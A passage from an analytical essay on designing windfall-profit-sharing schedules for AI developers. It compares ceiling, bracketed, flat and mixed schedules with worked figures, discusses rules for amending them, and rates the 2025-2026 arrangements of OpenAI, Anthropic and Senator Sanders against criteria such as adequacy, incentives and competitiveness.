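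Anthropic's charter also contains a good model for changing terms without a negotiation. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes how a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain, for 90 days in a row, in the company that holds their special share. After the transition, that share is cancelled without payment. The board then divides into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms. The company's reason, quoted by KSL, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Because the trigger, the delay and the result are all fixed beforehand, nobody has to decide them when they would gain from the answer.

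A statute is more binding than any of these because a firm cannot amend it, though a company with a windfall could afford a great deal of lobbying to have the legislature change it. The strongest arrangement would probably be a fund that holds shares and a law that forbids it to give them up without a court's approval.

### Rules for amending a schedule

A clause that forbids amendments does not work, because the two parties to a contract can usually agree to delete it. OpenAI's profit cap was removed by this kind of agreement. Amendments must therefore require the consent of someone outside the contract, and the amount of protection should depend on who gains from the change.

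| Proposed change | Who must agree | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a discontinued index or accounting standard | An independent expert | The amount owed in agreed test cases moves by no more than 1% |
| Raising the payment | The firm and the trustees | The parties publish the change |
| Lowering the payment | The firm, the trustees and a court or attorney general | The firm compensates the fund, and the change takes effect after five years |
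| Choosing new recipients | The trustees | The firm and its managers get no say |

The test cases would be a handful of imaginary firms with different profits. An accountant would calculate each firm's payment under the old and new terms, to catch changes that sound technical but alter the payment. If the parties started the 20% rate at 1.2% of GWP instead of 1%, the firm in the 2060 example would owe $102 billion a year less, a cut of 21%. At a 10% discount rate, the firm would have to pay about $1 trillion for that concession.

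The five-year delay stops a firm from seeking relief when it can see the windfall coming. Even a firm that crossed the whole 1% bracket in three or four years would have to ask for a lower rate before it made its first small payment.

A delay of that length would be too long in an emergency, for example if a signatory faced bankruptcy because its profit had collapsed after a good year. The contract could let the trustees postpone a payment in such cases and charge interest at the firm's own cost of borrowing, so that the fund's claim keeps its value.

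## Which criteria conflict, and how can a schedule balance them?

Improving a schedule on one of the six criteria often makes it worse on another. For example, rules that make a schedule hard to amend also make it hard to correct. Some of these tradeoffs are large and others are small.

### Three schedules on the same firms

The table applies three schedules to the same pre-tax profits: Bostrom's ceiling, the 2020 brackets and a flat 5% of all profit. The marginal rate is in parentheses.

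| Firm | 100% above $1 trillion | 2020 brackets | Flat 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of $50 billion, GWP of $120 trillion | Nothing (0%) | Nothing (0%) | $2.5 billion (5%) |
| Profit of $5 trillion, GWP of $268 trillion | $4 trillion (100%) | $488 billion (20%) | $250 billion (5%) |
| Profit of $5 trillion, GWP of $536 trillion | $4 trillion (100%) | $45 billion (1%) | $250 billion (5%) |

The ceiling looks by far the most adequate. It would raise $4 trillion, enough to give ten billion people $400 each, compared with $49 under the brackets and $25 under the flat share. But the firm keeps nothing it earns past $1 trillion, and it owes nothing if it stops there. The brackets leave the firm 80 cents of its next dollar before tax, and the flat share leaves it 95 cents.

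When GWP doubles, only the payment under the brackets changes, and its 91% fall is too large. The flat share does not depend on GWP, but it has no threshold that growth could make obsolete. Under it, a firm whose profit grows at the same rate as the world economy would pay the same fraction of GWP every year.

The flat share is also the only schedule that collects anything from the $50 billion firm, since the brackets start at $120 billion in that economy. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier. A flat 5% share would have collected $80 million for the first half of 2026 and nothing for the same period in 2025, while the other two schedules would have collected nothing for either period.

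All three need a definition of profit. The flat share needs nothing else, while the brackets also need an estimate of GWP.

The ceiling would hurt a signatory's competitiveness the most. In the earlier example, two rivals are each worth $1 trillion, half of each firm's value comes from the chance of a windfall, and only one firm signs. The ceiling would take 80% of a $5 trillion profit, so the signatory's value would fall by 40%, and it would have to sell 8.3% of itself instead of 5% to raise $50 billion. Under either the flat share or the brackets, its value would fall by about 5%, and it would sell 5.3%. These two schedules therefore cost investors nearly the same, although they pay out in very different circumstances.

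### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the parties raise the rate on profit above 1% of GWP from 20% to 50% to bring in more money. The firm with $5 trillion of profit then owes $1,184 billion instead of $488 billion. If it can't deduct the payment, it keeps 29 cents of its next dollar after tax instead of 59. The higher rate would still raise more money unless it cut profit by more than 28%, to about $3.6 trillion. The fund's revenue is therefore a poor guide to the right rate, because it doesn't reflect the products the firm decides not to build.

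Exempting a normal return on capital could protect investment, but it would give the parties more to argue about. In the earlier example of a firm with $10 trillion of capital and an exempt return of 10%, an auditor who valued the capital at $12 trillion would cut the bill from $288 billion to $248 billion. Such a dispute is likely with an AI developer because accounting rules make it write off most research immediately, so its most valuable models may hardly appear among its assets.

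Baunsgaard and Vernon find the same conflict in oil taxation. They rate a charge on cash flow above a set return high on targeting economic rent and medium on administrative complexity. An extra tax on company profits rates low to medium on targeting and low on complexity, and a royalty that varies with the oil price rates low on both. Their example shows how a royalty, which has a simpler base, can collect less public revenue than a profit share when the price rises. A company with costs of $6 sells $10 of oil, and then the price rises by half, which raises revenue to $15 and profit from $4 to $9. A 4% royalty and a 10% profit share would each collect 40 cents before the rise, but afterwards the royalty would collect 60 cents and the profit share 90 cents.

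Indexing the thresholds to GWP also makes a schedule harder to check, but that drawback is reasonable to accept. If two statisticians disagreed about GWP by 5%, the bill in the 2060 example would change by about $26 billion, or 5%. Without an index, ten years of 30% growth would let an ordinary successful company cross a threshold meant for windfalls.

Flexibility and credibility are not among the six criteria, but they conflict too. Suppose a firm signs in 2026, earns its windfall in 2060, and has a 3% chance each year of persuading the other party to drop the schedule. The schedule then has about a 36% chance of surviving until 2060. If the yearly chance of persuasion is 1%, the schedule's chance of surviving is 71%.

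Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of a company's promise to come when public benefit "becomes costly", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer because they can weigh other interests, but that freedom also lets them favour shareholders, for example by declining to add stock to a public fund.

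Governments can also go back on a bargain. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* that the US government holds about 10% of Intel, and that President Trump said in May he should have asked for more. Investors might therefore doubt that a 5% public stake would stay at 5%. Baunsgaard and Vernon offer a partial solution, arguing that a charge that already rises with profit gives investors more certainty because politicians feel less pressure to invent a new tax when a windfall arrives. On this point adequacy and credibility support each other, since a flat 5% of a $5 trillion profit would leave shareholders with so much that a legislature might well demand a larger share.

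### How other frameworks order the criteria

Published frameworks tend to list criteria without ranking them. O'Keefe and colleagues do not weight their six criteria, and Baunsgaard and Vernon only list efficiency, ease of collection, equity and the ability to raise revenue. Efficiency corresponds roughly to incentive compatibility, ease of collection to transparency, and revenue to adequacy. Baunsgaard and Vernon's IMF list has no equivalent of competitiveness, probably because an oil field cannot move to another country.

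Baunsgaard and Vernon's advice does imply, however, that efficiency comes before simplicity in the long run. Where a tax office lacks the staff to run a well-targeted charge, they would make improving the office a priority, although they accept that immediate policy may have to work within its limits. Governments made the opposite choice for seabed mining in 1994, when they asked for a simple system that was cheap to run. An AI schedule would cover a few very large groups with audited accounts, so putting efficiency first suits it better once payments are large.

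Bova, Müller and Harack's *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) prioritizes competitiveness and safety, judging a Clause by whether firms would rationally join and whether the race becomes safer. The paper models the Clause as one flat share of the prize and leaves the finer details of the 2020 schedule to later research, so it does not show how a set of brackets would trade one criterion against another.

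Senator Sanders bases his plan on ownership. In Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* (2026), he argues that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and prefers to tax the companies' stock because it is far more valuable than their profits. The resulting fund would also have some influence over how the companies are run, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. None of the six criteria covers public control, so a rating based on them will undervalue the plan for anyone who cares about it.

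### Rating the arrangements of 2025 and 2026

Adequacy depends on what a fund spends as well as what it owns. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had owned its new stake for only two months. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on AI, which would take 25 years to spend at the $1 billion promised for this year. Anthropic's fund has so far announced $200 million for research on how AI affects workers, about 0.25% of the fund's value, judging by the figures in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

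Anthropic's share offering provides some evidence on competitiveness too. The company sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, a month after it announced the 5% commitment. Investors might have paid more without the commitment, but it did not prevent the largest share offering in history.

| Criterion | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's fund | 5% from each leading company | Sanders's bill |
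|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Fair: OpenAI has not published the size of the warrant | Fair: the next threshold is public, at about $124.50 a share, but the board need not add the stock | Good: share registers would show who had paid | Good: one transfer leaves nothing to calculate later |
| Scale-sensitivity | Poor: rapid growth everywhere could trigger the warrant | Poor: the steps depend only on Anthropic's own value | Fair: there is no threshold to become outdated | Fair: the stake rises and falls with the companies' place in the economy |
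| Adequacy | Fair: the stake is large, but spending is low so far | Fair: the stake grows only if the board agrees | Poor: it would pay about $44 a year per American | Fair: it would pay about $440 a year per American |
| Near-windfall commitment | Good: the Foundation already owns its stake | Good: the fund already holds the first 5% | Good: companies would pay before any windfall | Poor: half a company is not a small first payment |
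| Incentive compatibility | Fair: the warrant has a cliff at ten times the starting price | Fair: each step takes 2% from the other holders at once | Good: the fund would bear its share of the cost of new projects | Fair: founders would expect to lose half of a new company |
| Competitiveness | Fair: some rivals can offer investors a larger share | Good: investors still bought the shares eagerly | Good: the leading US developers would give up the same share | Poor: foreign rivals would keep all their stock |

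The voluntary arrangements do best on near-windfall commitment, the criterion on which the 2020 brackets are weakest. None of the four arrangements takes a larger share as a firm grows relative to the world economy.

Political promises are much larger than the estimated payments. Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* reports that President Trump said a public stake in AI companies would make Americans "rich", while industry figures were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. On the assumptions under which a 5% stake would pay each American $44 a year, a 1% stake would pay about $9.

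A company's willingness to hand over a small stake is weak evidence that the stake is fair. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. The OpenAI Foundation's much larger share was also disputed. According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argued that a fair-market-value transaction would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

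### Conflicts that better design can remove

Baunsgaard and Vernon recommend adding a rent-based charge to royalties and ordinary corporate tax, which bring in steadier revenue. An AI schedule can combine instruments in the same way. The mixed schedule in the table takes 5% of all profit up to 1% of GWP and applies the 2020 schedule's 20% and 50% rates above that.

| Firm | 2020 brackets | Mixed schedule |
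|---|---|---|
| Profit of $50 billion, GWP of $120 trillion | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| Profit of $5 trillion, GWP of $268 trillion | $488 billion | $598 billion |
| Profit of $5 trillion, GWP of $536 trillion | $45 billion | $250 billion |

The mixed schedule raises $110 billion more from the windfall, yet the firm still keeps 80 cents of its next dollar before tax, because the extra money comes from the lower slice of its profit. When GWP doubles, the payment falls by 58% instead of 91%. Because of the flat part, though, the $1 trillion signatory would lose about 8.5% of its value instead of 4.9%, and it would have to sell 5.5% of itself to raise $50 billion.

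Most of the remaining difficulties with the flat part disappear if the firm pays it by handing over 5% of its shares when it signs. Nobody would need to audit the firm's profit until it approached 1% of GWP, and by then the sums involved would easily justify the cost of an audit.

An independent trust should hold the shares and choose the recipients later. This keeps spending flexible without making the promised amount less credible. It also addresses an accounting professor's complaint, reported by Pollard and Grantham-Philips, that the wider goals of Anthropic's fund are "yet-to-be-specified".

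Later public steps should follow a formula that investors can price. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that Anthropic's early announcement helped potential investors "know what they're buying". It helped with the first 5%, but less with the optional steps.

An obligation on every leading firm would remove most of the conflict between adequacy and competitiveness, at least among domestic rivals, but not the conflict between adequacy and incentives. Under a 50% rate that firms can't deduct from their taxable income, a project with a 20% return before tax would yield only 5.8%, whether one firm or all of them had to pay, and investors would invest in another industry. Altman's plan for a 5% stake in each leading company requires the companies' agreement, which Avcioglu reports was uncertain. The stake in OpenAI would have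 been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation.

### Choices that depend on values

The most important remaining conflict is how much output to give up for redistribution. Suppose the 50% rate causes the firm in the 2060 example to earn $4.5 trillion instead of $5 trillion. It owes $934 billion, so the public gains $446 billion. Shareholders lose $946 billion before tax, or about $2.12 for every dollar the public receives, and customers may lose some products.

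Whether that is a good trade depends on who gets the money. On the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to a person living on $800 a year as to one living on $80,000. A fund for people in extreme poverty would justify the loss many times over. The case for the trade is much weaker if the government divides the money equally among the citizens of a rich country.

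People also disagree about why the public should receive anything, and the reason affects whether to index the thresholds. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to help with the harm that AI may cause and to limit the concentration of wealth. On that view, a firm that makes up less of the world economy should pay a smaller share, which favours the indexed brackets. Sanders argues that AI is a product of humanity's collective knowledge. If so, the public's claim resembles a part-owner's, which favours a flat share, because a part-owner's percentage does not shrink when the rest of the world becomes richer.

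Another choice is between steady revenue and insurance against a sudden transformation. A firm with a 99% chance of earning $50 billion in a year and a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion would pay an average of $5.0 billion under the flat 5% share and $4.9 billion under the 2020 brackets. Half of the flat share's average revenue comes from the ordinary outcome, while all of the brackets' revenue comes from the windfall. A fund that helps poor people today would choose the flat share, while one that exists to replace wages after a sudden transformation would prefer the brackets. If the chance of a windfall were 10%, the brackets would raise an average of $49 billion and the flat share $27 billion, so choosing the flat share would mean giving up about $22 billion a year on average.

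The last disagreement is over whether firms should have strong incentives at all. People who mainly want new medicines and cheaper services sooner will count every project that a high rate deters as a loss, while people who fear a race to build dangerous systems may welcome the deterrence. In Gan's model of competing labs, a share of around two-thirds of the prize is needed to slow the labs substantially. A rate that high, applied to every leading developer, would do well on adequacy and might make the race safer, but it would fail the criterion of incentive compatibility by design.
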